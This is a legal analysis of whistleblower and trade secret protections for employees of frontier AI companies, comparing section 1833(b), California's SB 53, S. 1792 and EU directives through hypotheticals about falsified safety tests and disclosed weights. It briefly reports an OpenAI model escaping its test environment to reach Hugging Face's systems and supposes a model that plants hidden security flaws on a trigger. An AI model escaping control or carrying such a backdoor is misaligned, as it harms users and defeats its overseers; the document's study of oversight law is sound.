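In the United States, whistleblower immunity usually does not cover warnings about AI dangers when no law has been broken. Section 1833(b) protects a confidential report to an official or a lawyer only if its purpose is "reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law," and few American laws prohibit a company from building or releasing a dangerous AI model. An employee who warns the government about such a model and attaches confidential evidence may have no immunity if the company sues her for disclosing a trade secret.

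*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs a routine safety test on its new model. The test shows that someone who gets past the model's safeguards can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model anyway, with protections that its own staff think are easy to get around. In the paper's example, the company also misrepresents the test results in public. If it had not, it would be hard to name a law it had broken.

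Suppose an engineer on the company's testing team sends the test records to a federal official in confidence. The records contain the company's prompts and scoring rules, which are trade secrets. Her immunity depends on whether she suspected a violation of some law.

Government requests do not help a whistleblower if companies are free to refuse them. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners," according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Submission is voluntary, so an employee who reveals that her company skipped the review is not reporting a violation.

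### How weak or mistaken can a suspicion be?

Section 1833(b), as printed by PolicyRisk, does not require the suspicion to be reasonable or correct. By contrast, California's newer whistleblower law, SB 53, requires "reasonable cause to believe," and a pending Senate bill protects what a person "reasonably believes." This difference suggests that a weak suspicion is enough for the immunity, as long as the engineer sincerely held it.

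A mistake about the law is a harder case than a mistake about the facts. Suppose the engineer believes that a company needs federal approval to release a model this capable, but no such rule exists. The company would argue that nobody can violate a law that doesn't exist. The engineer has the better argument, because the immunity also covers "investigating," which may include finding out whether any law applies. Her position is strongest if she takes the records to a lawyer and asks whether one does.

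Unclear law can even help a whistleblower under section 1833(b), because doubt about whether conduct is legal is a good basis for suspecting that it isn't. Bullock and Arnold think that after a disaster, a prosecutor might fit the company's conduct under one of the country's very broad criminal statutes, but they call its illegality "highly uncertain." They treat this uncertainty, though, as a reason for new protection against retaliation.

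An employee who knows the law well may have a weaker claim to immunity. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated." Someone who signed such a letter would struggle to persuade a judge that she suspected the same risks were illegal.

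Warnings about future dangers are also difficult to fit into the immunity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the risk and told the government. She would have had a poor claim to the section 1833(b) immunity, because at that point she could report only a danger, not a suspected violation of law.

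Article 5(b) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive is wider because it covers "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" as well as illegal activity. An engineer in Europe could argue that releasing a model with safeguards the staff do not trust is misconduct, even if it is legal. The company would reply that it made a commercial judgment about risk, as every manufacturer does. Her case would be much stronger if the company had also hidden the test results, because a court can more easily treat dishonesty as misconduct.

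### Duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Lawmakers can narrow the American gap without changing section 1833(b) by creating duties that an AI company can violate. California did this in SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

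A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and none may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models.

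The duty to follow the framework may be the most useful one for a whistleblower. Suppose the company's framework promises an outside review before the release of any model that fails a test for catastrophic risk. If the company skips the review, it breaks state law, and the engineer has a violation to report under section 1833(b). A framework that only promises to "consider" the results would be much harder to violate. SB 53 also does not require developers to take reasonable care in general, though its opening findings say that safety will partly depend on such care.

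The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law without facing that penalty. An employee who reports the lie should still have the immunity, because section 1833(b) requires a suspected violation and does not mention penalties.

SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Two weeks before the governor signed the bill, Hattingh warned that companies could use such rules to hide safety-critical details. Hattingh also warned that California's bill, unlike similar ones in three other states, did not let the attorney general request the unredacted document. The final text does not add that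 power. An insider may therefore be the state's best chance of learning that a redaction hides a bad test result. The insider could report the redaction as a suspected violation, because SB 53 permits only necessary redactions.

New York's RAISE Act, which creates similar duties, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it along the lines of SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state will be able to seek penalties for false statements. A company cannot violate these duties before the act takes effect, so an engineer who reports before then that a company falls short of them must suspect a breach of some other law to be covered.

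### False safety test results

Suppose the engineer's company is a large frontier developer in San Francisco. It states in a published report that its new model refused all 50 requests for help with a biological weapon. She finds records showing that the model gave expert-level help 12 times. She sends the records, including the confidential scoring rules, to the California attorney general's office in confidence.

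She has good reason to suspect a violation of SB 53. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the dangers the law lists, and the company had to summarize its test results. Reporting a false number could violate both that duty and the ban on misleading statements. Section 1833(b) should protect her from a trade secret claim, as long as her only purpose is to report the suspected violation.

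The company might answer that its grading software mislabeled the 12 responses and nobody noticed. SB 53's ban does not apply to a statement the company made in good faith if it was reasonable under the circumstances. Even if that defense succeeds, the engineer keeps her immunity, because she suspected a violation when she reported it.

Now suppose the false results concern conventional explosives. LawAI used a similar example to criticize an early draft of SB 53, whose list of dangers left out attacks with ordinary explosives. The final list leaves them out too. But a company that lies about its product may be breaking other laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, which can include false safety claims to customers. Securities law forbids material misstatements to investors in connection with a sale of shares, even if the company is private. The engineer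 would have a stronger basis for suspecting a violation if she had seen the false number in a sales presentation or a document for investors.

| What the engineer reports in confidence | Law the company may have broken | Section 1833(b) immunity |
|---|---|---|
| False published results about biological weapons | SB 53, and possibly consumer or securities law | Yes |
| False published results about conventional explosives | Possibly consumer or securities law | Probably |
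| Accurate results, but a release that breaks the company's published framework | SB 53 | Yes |
| A serious danger that the company had no duty to disclose and did not lie about | None that is obvious | Doubtful |

Bullock and Arnold doubt that the company's conduct in their example is illegal overall, but its false statements are the part most likely to break a law. An engineer who reports the false statements along with the danger therefore has a much better claim to immunity than one who reports only the danger.

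### Which reports does SB 53 protect from retaliation?

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the California Labor Code. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company violated SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require a violation of law.

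The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
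- evading the control of its developer or user

In an example from Gantt, a Harvard law student, an employee reveals that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. That disclosure would probably fall short. Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example might also fail, since tens of millions of dollars is far below $1 billion. The engineer would have to show that disabling critical infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. She would also have to show that the model could attack without meaningful human oversight, because helping a human hacker is not on the list.

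Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. The engineer on the testing team qualifies, but a salesperson who notices the false number probably does not. LawAI had praised the early draft for including contractors and unpaid advisers, who might test models from outside the company, but the final version leaves them out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The word "illusion" fits the situation of an outside tester, but it is too strong for someone on the company's own safety team.

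If a covered employee shows in court that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. She can also recover legal fees if she wins. It is too early to know how many people use these protections, since the attorney general's annual summaries of employee reports begin only in 2027.

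### Does California law protect the disclosure of trade secrets?

SB 53 gives employees no immunity under trade secret law. Section 1107.1 forbids developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, which should stop a developer from using an NDA against the employee. But a developer can bring a trade secret claim without relying on a contract.

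The engineer could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation. This might defeat a claim under California's trade secret law, but it is unlikely to defeat one under the DTSA, because a state cannot take away a right to sue that Congress created.

The gap is clearest when the company has followed every rule. Suppose it publishes accurate results and keeps to its framework, but the model it releases poses a catastrophic risk. The engineer sends her test records to the attorney general because she fears a disaster, though she does not suspect that anyone broke the law. SB 53 forbids the company from firing her for this, but section 1833(b) does not stop it from suing her.

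The California legislature expected these reports to contain sensitive information. It exempted them from the state's public records law and told officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing the reports on. If the engineer does suspect a violation, these rules help her show that she disclosed the secrets in confidence.

An older statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects far more people. It covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or to someone responsible within the company. The salesperson could rely on it to report the false test results. LawAI calls it the most important existing whistleblower law for employees at frontier AI companies, but criticizes it for leaving out dangers that break no law.

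Subdivision (g) of section 1102.5, as printed by FindLaw, also exempts an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information." The company could therefore argue that it fired the salesperson for disclosing a secret and that section 1102.5 does not protect her. If she had sent the secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation, she might be immune from a trade secret suit but still lose her job.

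She could reasonably argue that a disclosure that federal law protects does not "violate" confidentiality in the relevant sense. But subdivision (g) does not mention the federal immunity, and the immunity only blocks liability. Section 1107.1 has no exclusion for trade secrets, so the engineer on the safety team is better protected from dismissal than the salesperson.

### The federal proposals

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would cover many more dangers than SB 53. Senator Grassley, who had co-sponsored the section 1833(b) immunity, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or responsible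 people within the company.

Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an "AI violation" includes any violation of federal law related to AI, as well as a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that a law was broken and would only need to act in good faith. The bill requires somewhat more than good faith, because a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong must have held a reasonable belief.

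AIWI wants to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond" because they might require an employee to prove both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly. They also give the company an obvious defense, since it could call almost any safeguard an appropriate response. AIWI adds that the bill leaves out violations of state law, although states such as California and New York are regulating AI faster than Congress.

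The main right S. 1792 would create is freedom from retaliation. The bill does not mention trade secrets or block any lawsuit against a whistleblower, so a company could still sue for misappropriation without relying on an NDA. Bullock and Arnold therefore go too far when they write that the bill "clearly resolves the NDA issue" because no contract could waive the rights it creates.

The bill's wording could even let trade secret law weaken its protection against retaliation. The bill protects employees from retaliation "because of any lawful act" in providing information. If the engineer sends an official secret test records about a danger that breaks no law, she has no section 1833(b) immunity. The company could argue that her disclosure was misappropriation and therefore not a "lawful act," so the bill does not protect her job either. The text allows this argument, though a court might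 reject it because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

She might make the reverse argument that a failure to respond to a danger is now a "violation of law" under section 1833(b), because Congress called it an "AI violation." This argument is weak because S. 1792 defines the term to decide which reports it protects, and it does not forbid companies to respond badly to a danger.

BillTrack50 lists no action on S. 1792 since the Senate referred it to committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792. If that description is right, the amendment would also forbid retaliation but not give immunity from trade secret claims. Sayidali and colleagues praise it for extending protection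 to contractors, although S. 1792 already covers them.

Offering an amendment does not make it part of the bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 shows dozens of amendments to the same defense bill that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table," which leaves them available for a later vote. On August 20, 2026, Sayidali and colleagues still described the whistleblower amendment as a proposal.

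The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is at an earlier stage. The discussion draft, dated June 2, 2026, leaves blanks for details such as the committee that would consider it. One part combines transparency rules for frontier AI with whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues write that the federal proposals generally protect reasonable beliefs, allow both internal and external reports, and bar agreements that force disputes into private arbitration. These are features of anti-retaliation law, and none would block a trade secret claim. The draft's transparency rules might help more, because if a company broke them, its employees would have a violation of federal law to report.

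| Law or proposal | Dangers that break no law | Retaliation | Trade secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b) | Not covered by the confidential report route | Not forbidden | Yes |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only | Forbidden against safety staff | No |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Not covered | Forbidden, with an exception for trade secret information | No |
| S. 1792 | Substantial and specific dangers | Forbidden | No |
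| Defense bill amendment | Probably the same as S. 1792 | Forbidden | Probably not |

### Should the law cover dangers that break no law?

Bullock and Arnold argue that whistleblower protections should cover warnings about AI dangers even when no law has been broken, because technology changes faster than law. They compare AI to Napster, the file-sharing service. When it appeared in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were illegal, and courts were still settling the legality of its successors in 2005. A dangerous AI model could do serious harm in much less time. The people who build a model may also be the only ones who understand its risks, and the United States has few mandatory ways of getting that information from them.

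Laws in other fields already protect warnings about danger when no law has been broken. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and courts have not read that standard as requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Railroad workers can report hazardous conditions. Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception, but LawAI points out that Illinois also protects reports of danger.

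However, these are anti-retaliation laws, so they are only partial precedents for a trade secret immunity. A railroad worker can usually describe a cracked rail without revealing anything valuable to a competitor, but an AI tester may have to reveal how a test works before anyone can judge the result.

Menell defends the section 1833(b) immunity by arguing that the company loses only its ability to hide a violation. That argument is weaker when there is no violation, because a company that obeys the law has a better claim to keep its research private. But a confidential report still does not give the secret to competitors.

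LawAI's main concern is a law that would protect every disclosure about frontier models. Under such a law, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring an employee who had access to them, and developers would have less reason to invest in research. The law might also protect someone who published details of a dangerous capability, which could help criminals or hostile states reproduce it.

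These are strong reasons not to protect publication or disclosure to a new employer, but weaker reasons to deny immunity for a confidential report to the government. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers while keeping the existing requirements of confidentiality and a single purpose. It would also need to require that the employee reasonably believe the danger exists. Almost any capable AI model could help somebody do harm, so an immunity for merely "suspected" dangers would cover nearly anything an employee chose to send an official.

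Even then, hostile states could still steal secrets from a poorly protected government office. LawAI suggests limiting protection to reports made to a designated office or hotline that can handle them securely. Section 1833(b) has no such limit, so a whistleblower can send an AI company's secrets to any federal, state or local official, including a town council member with an ordinary email account.

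## How far do these laws shield disclosure of AI code, weights and evaluation methods?

No court appears to have applied section 1833(b) or Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive to AI code, model weights or evaluation methods. AI companies have mostly fought over secrets with rivals and departing staff, while employees who raised safety concerns have mostly sued over losing their jobs. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, brought such a suit in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Devin Kim sued xAI on June 9, 2026, after the company dismissed him days before he was due to present safety findings to its leadership, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Neither suit concerns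 whether an employee may disclose the company's secrets.

Any answer has to rely on the wording of the laws and on rulings about other industries, and a judge could disagree with it.

In one example, a San Francisco engineer's company reported that its new model refused all 50 requests for help with a biological weapon, but the test records show 12 expert-level answers. The engineer and a colleague in the company's European office have both seen the records.

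### A written account for a state official

The engineer writes an account for the California attorney general's office. She describes the test, quotes the company's scoring rules, gives the real results and asks the office to keep all of it confidential.

She has a strong claim to the section 1833(b) immunity because she is an individual writing in confidence to a state official about a suspected violation of SB 53. Her claim would be almost as strong if the company had reported its results honestly but broken its own published safety framework. According to METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, a framework must also describe how the developer secures its model weights and works with outside parties, so an employee could report broken promises on those subjects too.

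The statute does not require her to leave anything out, though the company might object that she could have reported the number 12 without the scoring rules. The attorney general's office would need those rules to tell whether the model gave dangerous help or the company's grading software made a mistake. Hattingh makes a similar point about published safety documents, where a high-level description of a test may not be enough to convey the risk.

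She faces little other liability. She wrote the account herself from what she learned in her job, so she has no company files to return. SB 53 also stops the company from using an NDA against her, which OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* treats as one of the law's broader features. An outside contractor who tested the same model would not have that protection.

A whistleblower might still have to prove her immunity in court, so she should keep a copy of her account and of her request for confidentiality.

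Her European colleague would send the account to the EU's AI Office. According to the European Commission, companies that provide the most advanced models must evaluate them and mitigate systemic risks. Leaving 12 dangerous answers out of the evaluation could breach those duties if the company has put the model on the EU market. The colleague's disclosure would then be lawful under the Whistleblower Directive if he reasonably believed that the report was true and that disclosing the scoring rules was necessary to reveal the breach. He could also rely on Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive, but would have to show that he acted to protect the general public interest.

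### A code excerpt for a lawyer

The company's report also states that a filter blocks questions about biological weapons for every user. The engineer finds 30 lines of code that switch the filter off for the largest customers. She gives those lines to a lawyer in confidence and asks whether the company has broken the law.

The lawyer is a permitted recipient, and her question fits the word "investigating." The excerpt also contradicts a published statement, so she has a specific violation to suspect. If the company had never mentioned the filter, switching it off might be legal. She could still consult the lawyer, but the company could more easily argue that she did not suspect a violation.

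The company could struggle to show that 30 such lines are a trade secret at all. To qualify, they must have economic value because competitors do not know them, and a rival gains little from learning that a filter is off. Recital 14 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive excludes "trivial information" from the definition, but it also treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests. The company could argue that losing customers over the filter is that kind of harm. A court should be reluctant to accept this, because it would turn almost any embarrassing fact into a trade secret.

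The bigger dispute would be over how she obtained the excerpt. *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* is the closest precedent, and it favors her. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio rejected the trade secret claim over Michael Pircio's acquisition of the files, even though the companies alleged that some of them predated his employment. Other judges may treat copying separately from disclosure. The company could also sue her for breaking a promise to return its files, though a hacking claim would be weak if she used her own login to open the code.

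Few lawyers can read machine-learning code, so the lawyer may need to show the excerpt to an outside programmer, who is neither an official nor an attorney. The statute's phrase "directly or indirectly" applies to disclosures to officials, so it does not clearly protect this one. The lawyer could argue that an expert he hires under a duty of confidentiality is part of his own work for the client. That argument is sensible because lawyers routinely rely on experts, but no court seems to have tested it under section 1833(b). Sending the excerpt to an agency that employs its own specialists would be less risky.

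The European colleague has less certain protection at this stage, because he would probably have to rely on Article 5(d) if he consulted a private lawyer. Under Recital 21, courts should consider the value of the secret and the impact of the person's conduct. This would help him, because a short excerpt in a lawyer's files does the company almost no commercial harm.

### How much may a whistleblower disclose?

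Section 1833(b) contains no necessity test, and it does not limit the number of documents or require each one to be relevant. A judge who added a relevance test would restore a burden that, Menell argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the immunity was meant to remove.

However, the word "solely" can have a similar effect. The immunity applies to "the disclosure of a trade secret," and a large collection of files may contain hundreds of secrets. For each one, the company can ask what violation the whistleblower was reporting by disclosing it.

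Suppose the engineer is deciding how much code to give her lawyer. The 30 lines show that the filter is off. The whole safety program might show whether another filter replaced it, so she has a good reason to include that too. The company's entire code base would also reveal how it trains its models, which is unrelated to the filter. A court could treat the extra code as evidence that she had another purpose, such as taking it to a new employer. It would not have to, since she may not have known which files mattered.

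Past rulings do not establish how many pages an employee can safely disclose. The employee in *Christian v. Lannett* had immunity for more than 22,000 pages, but Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* explains that she disclosed them under a court order. A judge could hardly count the volume against her. In *Argos v. Young*, the employee cited his whistleblower lawsuit as proof of his purpose, but according to Mondaq, the case continued because of the allegedly unrelated documents.

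European law is stricter because of the words "directly relevant" in recital 20 of the Trade Secrets Directive. The colleague could easily justify disclosing the 30 lines, and could justify disclosing the safety program with some explanation, but he could not justify disclosing the training code. The Whistleblower Directive is a little more forgiving, since he needs only reasonable grounds to think the disclosure necessary.

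In both places, a whistleblower can start with the smallest set of files that makes the accusation clear. The lawyer or official can ask for more, and a written request is good evidence of why she provided the extra files.

### A full copy of the weights

Suppose the engineer gives a full copy of the model's weights to her lawyer or the attorney general's office. Both are permitted recipients under section 1833(b), which makes no exception for especially valuable secrets, but the company would dispute almost everything else about her claim to immunity.

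She may first have difficulty showing that she disclosed the weights to report or investigate a violation. Weights are an enormous set of numbers, and nobody can find a false test result by reading them. Seyfarth Shaw (2018) notes that the judge in *Unum v. Loftus* found it "unclear" what violation the employee was reporting or investigating. Weights without an explanation would create the same problem. She can solve it by adding a written account, but then the company will ask what the weights contribute. If the recipient is a lawyer, they usually add nothing, because he can give advice based on the account and the test records. They are more useful to a regulator, which could run the model and repeat the test.

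Weights are also much more dangerous to lose than documents. A test report shows a competitor how one test works, but anyone who obtains the weights can immediately use the model without the company's filters, and a court order cannot recall copies that have spread online. Criminals and hostile governments would want the weights too. An engineer who discloses weights to warn the state about a catastrophic risk could therefore help cause a catastrophe if they leak. According to METR, SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorized access to weights that leads to death or injury.

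That danger makes it harder to say what "in confidence" means. On a narrow reading, the phrase refers only to the understanding between the two people, so the engineer meets the condition if she asks for secrecy and the official agrees, even if his office has poor computer security. On a broader reading, she does not meet it if she knows that the official cannot protect what she discloses.

The narrow reading fits the text better, because Congress did not mention security measures. But what the engineer knew should still count as evidence. If she sends the weights to a small law firm that has told her it cannot store them safely, a judge could doubt that she cared about keeping them secret. The immunity's purpose also gives the broader reading some support. Menell writes that limiting disclosure to trusted intermediaries helps law enforcement "without risking commercial harm to legitimate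 trade secret owners." That harm could still occur if an official kept the weights secret, as the law requires, but a hacker stole them from his computer.

If the immunity fails, the engineer could owe a great deal of money. Under the statute, as published by WIPO, a court may measure damages by a reasonable royalty for "unauthorized disclosure or use." The company could therefore ask for what a buyer would have paid for access to the model, even if the lawyer never ran it. The engineer could reply that a lawyer who only stored the file got nothing worth paying for, which is a good argument for a low figure.

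The company would also have a better case than usual for asking a court to seize the copy without warning. The seizure rules suit this kind of material. The court must keep a seized storage device off any network unless both sides agree, and it must hold a hearing within seven days. But a seizure would be unlikely if the lawyer has already offered to lock the device away. The company would have more trouble getting a copy back from the attorney general's office, because section 1833(a)(1) exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies from the federal trade secret chapter.

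An engineer who discloses weights and wins immunity under section 1833(b) can still face other claims. AI companies have good reason to guard weights more closely than ordinary files, so she may not have had permission to open them. If so, she faces a serious computer-crime claim, which the immunity does not block. Export controls may also apply if a recipient is a foreign national.

The European colleague has a weak case. He would have to explain why the weights are directly relevant to the wrongdoing and, under the Whistleblower Directive, why he thought he needed to disclose them to reveal it. Both are hard to explain when the test records already show the 12 answers. The secret's great value would also count against him under recital 21. If he sent a dangerous model to someone who could not secure it, the company could dispute that he acted to protect the general public interest.

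### When only the model can prove the accusation

A strong reply is that some accusations are hard to check without the model. Suppose an employee claims that a model writes hidden security flaws into software whenever a user mentions a certain company. She has a few internal messages about it, but her employer says they describe an abandoned experiment. The only convincing test is to run the model and see what it writes.

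A false report about capabilities can raise the same difficulty. The company might say that the 12 dangerous answers came from an early version of its model. Asking the public chatbot the same questions would not show whether that is true, because filters outside the model may block the answers and the company can replace the model at any time. Hattingh accepts that understanding a risk may sometimes require "deep access" to databases or weights. But he was discussing what the public needs to know, and even his proposal to limit redactions allowed lawmakers to keep weights exempt.

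But a regulator can have access to a model without a copy of it, for example by running tests on the company's computers with its staff present. An employee's copy would also be imperfect evidence, since the company could claim that she had altered it or chosen an outdated version. The regulator would need the company's records to check.

If a regulator can demand access to a model, an employee can help most by explaining what to look for. She can name the model and its version, give the wording that triggers the hidden behavior and say when the company ran its tests. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models. Because the company might change the model before the office sees it, she could also report the model file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The office could use the fingerprint to check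 whether it had received the right version, but a competitor could not use it to run or rebuild the model.

European regulators can demand access to a model, which removes most of the reason for a whistleblower to disclose its weights. The case for disclosure is stronger in the United States. Federal review of new models is voluntary, and California's SB 53 does not let the state attorney general request even the unredacted version of a company's safety framework. The attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers, or sue the company and request the model as evidence. By then the company may have deleted the relevant version.

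Even so, the engineer should first send the attorney general's office a written account rather than the weights, because the office may find another way to check her claim. If it then asks for the weights in writing and explains how it will protect them, she can much more easily prove her purpose and that she disclosed them in confidence. The request would not excuse unlawful access to the files.

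A secure reporting office would make this easier. LawAI called the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security a natural choice if developers still had to report to it.

### Evaluation methods for a journalist

Section 1833(b) does not protect the engineer if she gives the test questions and scoring rules to a journalist, however serious the wrongdoing and even if the journalist carefully keeps them secret.

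*Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020), from the US District Court for the District of Nevada, describes a dispute between the carmaker and Martin Tripp, who worked at its Nevada battery factory. On May 27, 2018, Tripp told several reporters by email that the factory was wasting far more material than Tesla had disclosed, that the company was further from its production target than Elon Musk had claimed, and that changes to speed up production had created safety problems such as smoking batteries. Business Insider published two articles using information he provided.

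Tripp had asked to remain anonymous, but Tesla identified him in less than three weeks. It fired him on June 19 and sued him the next day under federal and state trade secret law and Nevada's computer-crime law, and for breach of contract and disloyalty. Tripp called himself a whistleblower, while Tesla considered him a misguided leaker who had misunderstood the figures.

Tesla sought about $167 million from Tripp for a fall in its share price after the articles appeared. The judge rejected those damages in September 2020 because no rational jury could find that Tripp had caused the fall, but she did not accept his other arguments. He then agreed to pay $400,000 and admitted violating trade secret laws and his confidentiality agreements, according to *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up* (Burnson, 2020).

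If Tripp had sent the same information in confidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission because he suspected that Tesla had misled investors, he would have had a good claim to immunity. The AI engineer has the same choice. If she goes to a journalist, she exposes herself to most of the claims that Tesla brought, and SB 53 would not protect her from retaliation for doing so. Damages might also be easier to prove against her than against Tripp, since a competitor could copy a published test, while the alleged harm in Tripp's case was a fall in Tesla's share price.

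She would reduce the risk by telling the journalist only about the false result. The company might still claim the real result is a trade secret, because it shows what the model can do. But the company would have lost much less, and would have to explain why a fact that contradicts its public report deserves protection.

The European colleague has a credible defense under Article 5, which does not limit who may receive a secret. He could argue that he was revealing misconduct or exercising his freedom of expression. The Whistleblower Directive would also protect him if he reasonably believed that the model posed an imminent danger to the public, or if the AI Office had received his report and failed to act in time.

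A court would probably distinguish between the result and the method. The public has a strong interest in knowing that a company lied about biological weapons, but less need for the 50 questions and the scoring rules. If those were published, developers could train their models to pass the test, and some questions might help someone build a weapon. If the journalist needs the rules only to verify the story and does not print them, the colleague has a stronger case because the company suffers less damage.

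### A US employee's report to the EU AI Office

The engineer might prefer the AI Office to a Californian agency because the office has more power over her company. The European Commission does not restrict the office's whistleblower tool to people who work in Europe, so an American employee can probably use it. But that does not mean she can safely include trade secrets in her report.

Section 1833(b) covers disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones, so an employee who reports to EU authorities has no immunity under it, even if she has good reasons and uses a secure reporting tool.

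European law adds little protection. Reports to the office now fall under the Whistleblower Directive, but a judge in San Francisco would normally apply American law to an American company's claim against its American employee. The directive would be more useful if the company sued her in Europe, but the court would first have to decide which country's law governs the claim, because recital 37 of the Trade Secrets Directive leaves that question to other rules.

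American law would still apply if she sent the report while on holiday in Paris. Section 1837 extends the federal trade secret chapter to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if any act in furtherance of the offense took place in the United States.

Disclosure to the AI Office also carries a small risk of prosecution under section 1831, the economic espionage offense, which covers benefits to a foreign government or "foreign instrumentality." It is unclear whether the office is an instrumentality, which the statute defines as a body that "a foreign government" substantially owns, controls or dominates. The office belongs to the European Commission, which serves a union of 27 countries, and no single government controls it. But a prosecutor could argue that the EU exercises governmental powers and is itself a foreign government for this purpose.

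Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue someone for sending a regulator a summary of a safety test. Sending an advanced model's weights to a foreign public body would look much more like the economic espionage that Congress meant to punish, whatever the sender's motives.

A better way for her to get the information to Brussels is to first show her evidence to an American lawyer in confidence. Section 1833(b) refers to a suspected violation of "law" without specifying American law, so she can argue that it covers advice about a breach of the EU's AI Act. A court might read "law" to mean only American law, but that would pose little risk to her if the same conduct may also violate SB 53. The lawyer can then help her write a report that identifies the model and test for the AI Office to examine, without revealing how the test works. The office can demand the remaining details from the company.

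Such a report would greatly reduce her legal risk but not remove it. If the company's internal results are trade secrets, even mentioning the 12 answers could lead to a claim. Reporting anonymously may delay a lawsuit, but it gives her no defense once the company finds out who she is.

### The five disclosures compared

The table covers a discloser who suspects a violation of law and has no other purpose. In the first four rows, the European column applies to the colleague who works in the EU.

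| Disclosure | Section 1833(b): met | Section 1833(b): disputed or missing | European law | Liability that remains in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written account of evaluation methods and results, to a state official | Recipient, confidentiality, purpose | Little, if she can prove what she sent and how | Probably protected if he reports to the AI Office | The cost of proving the immunity; a contract claim if SB 53 does not cover her |
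| Code excerpt showing a disabled safeguard, to an attorney | Recipient, confidentiality, purpose | Whether the immunity covers copying the code | Probably protected under Article 5(d) | Claims over copying or keeping the file |
| Full model weights, to an attorney or regulator | Recipient | Purpose, and confidentiality if storage is insecure | Doubtful, because of relevance and necessity | Large damages if the immunity fails; computer-crime, property, contract and export-control claims even if it succeeds |
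| Evaluation methods, to a journalist | None of the permitted routes | Recipient | Possibly protected for the false result; doubtful for the full methods | Trade secret, contract and disloyalty claims |
| US employee's report containing trade secrets, to the EU AI Office | Confidentiality and probably purpose | Recipient | May help if the company sues in Europe | Trade secret and contract claims; a small risk of prosecution |
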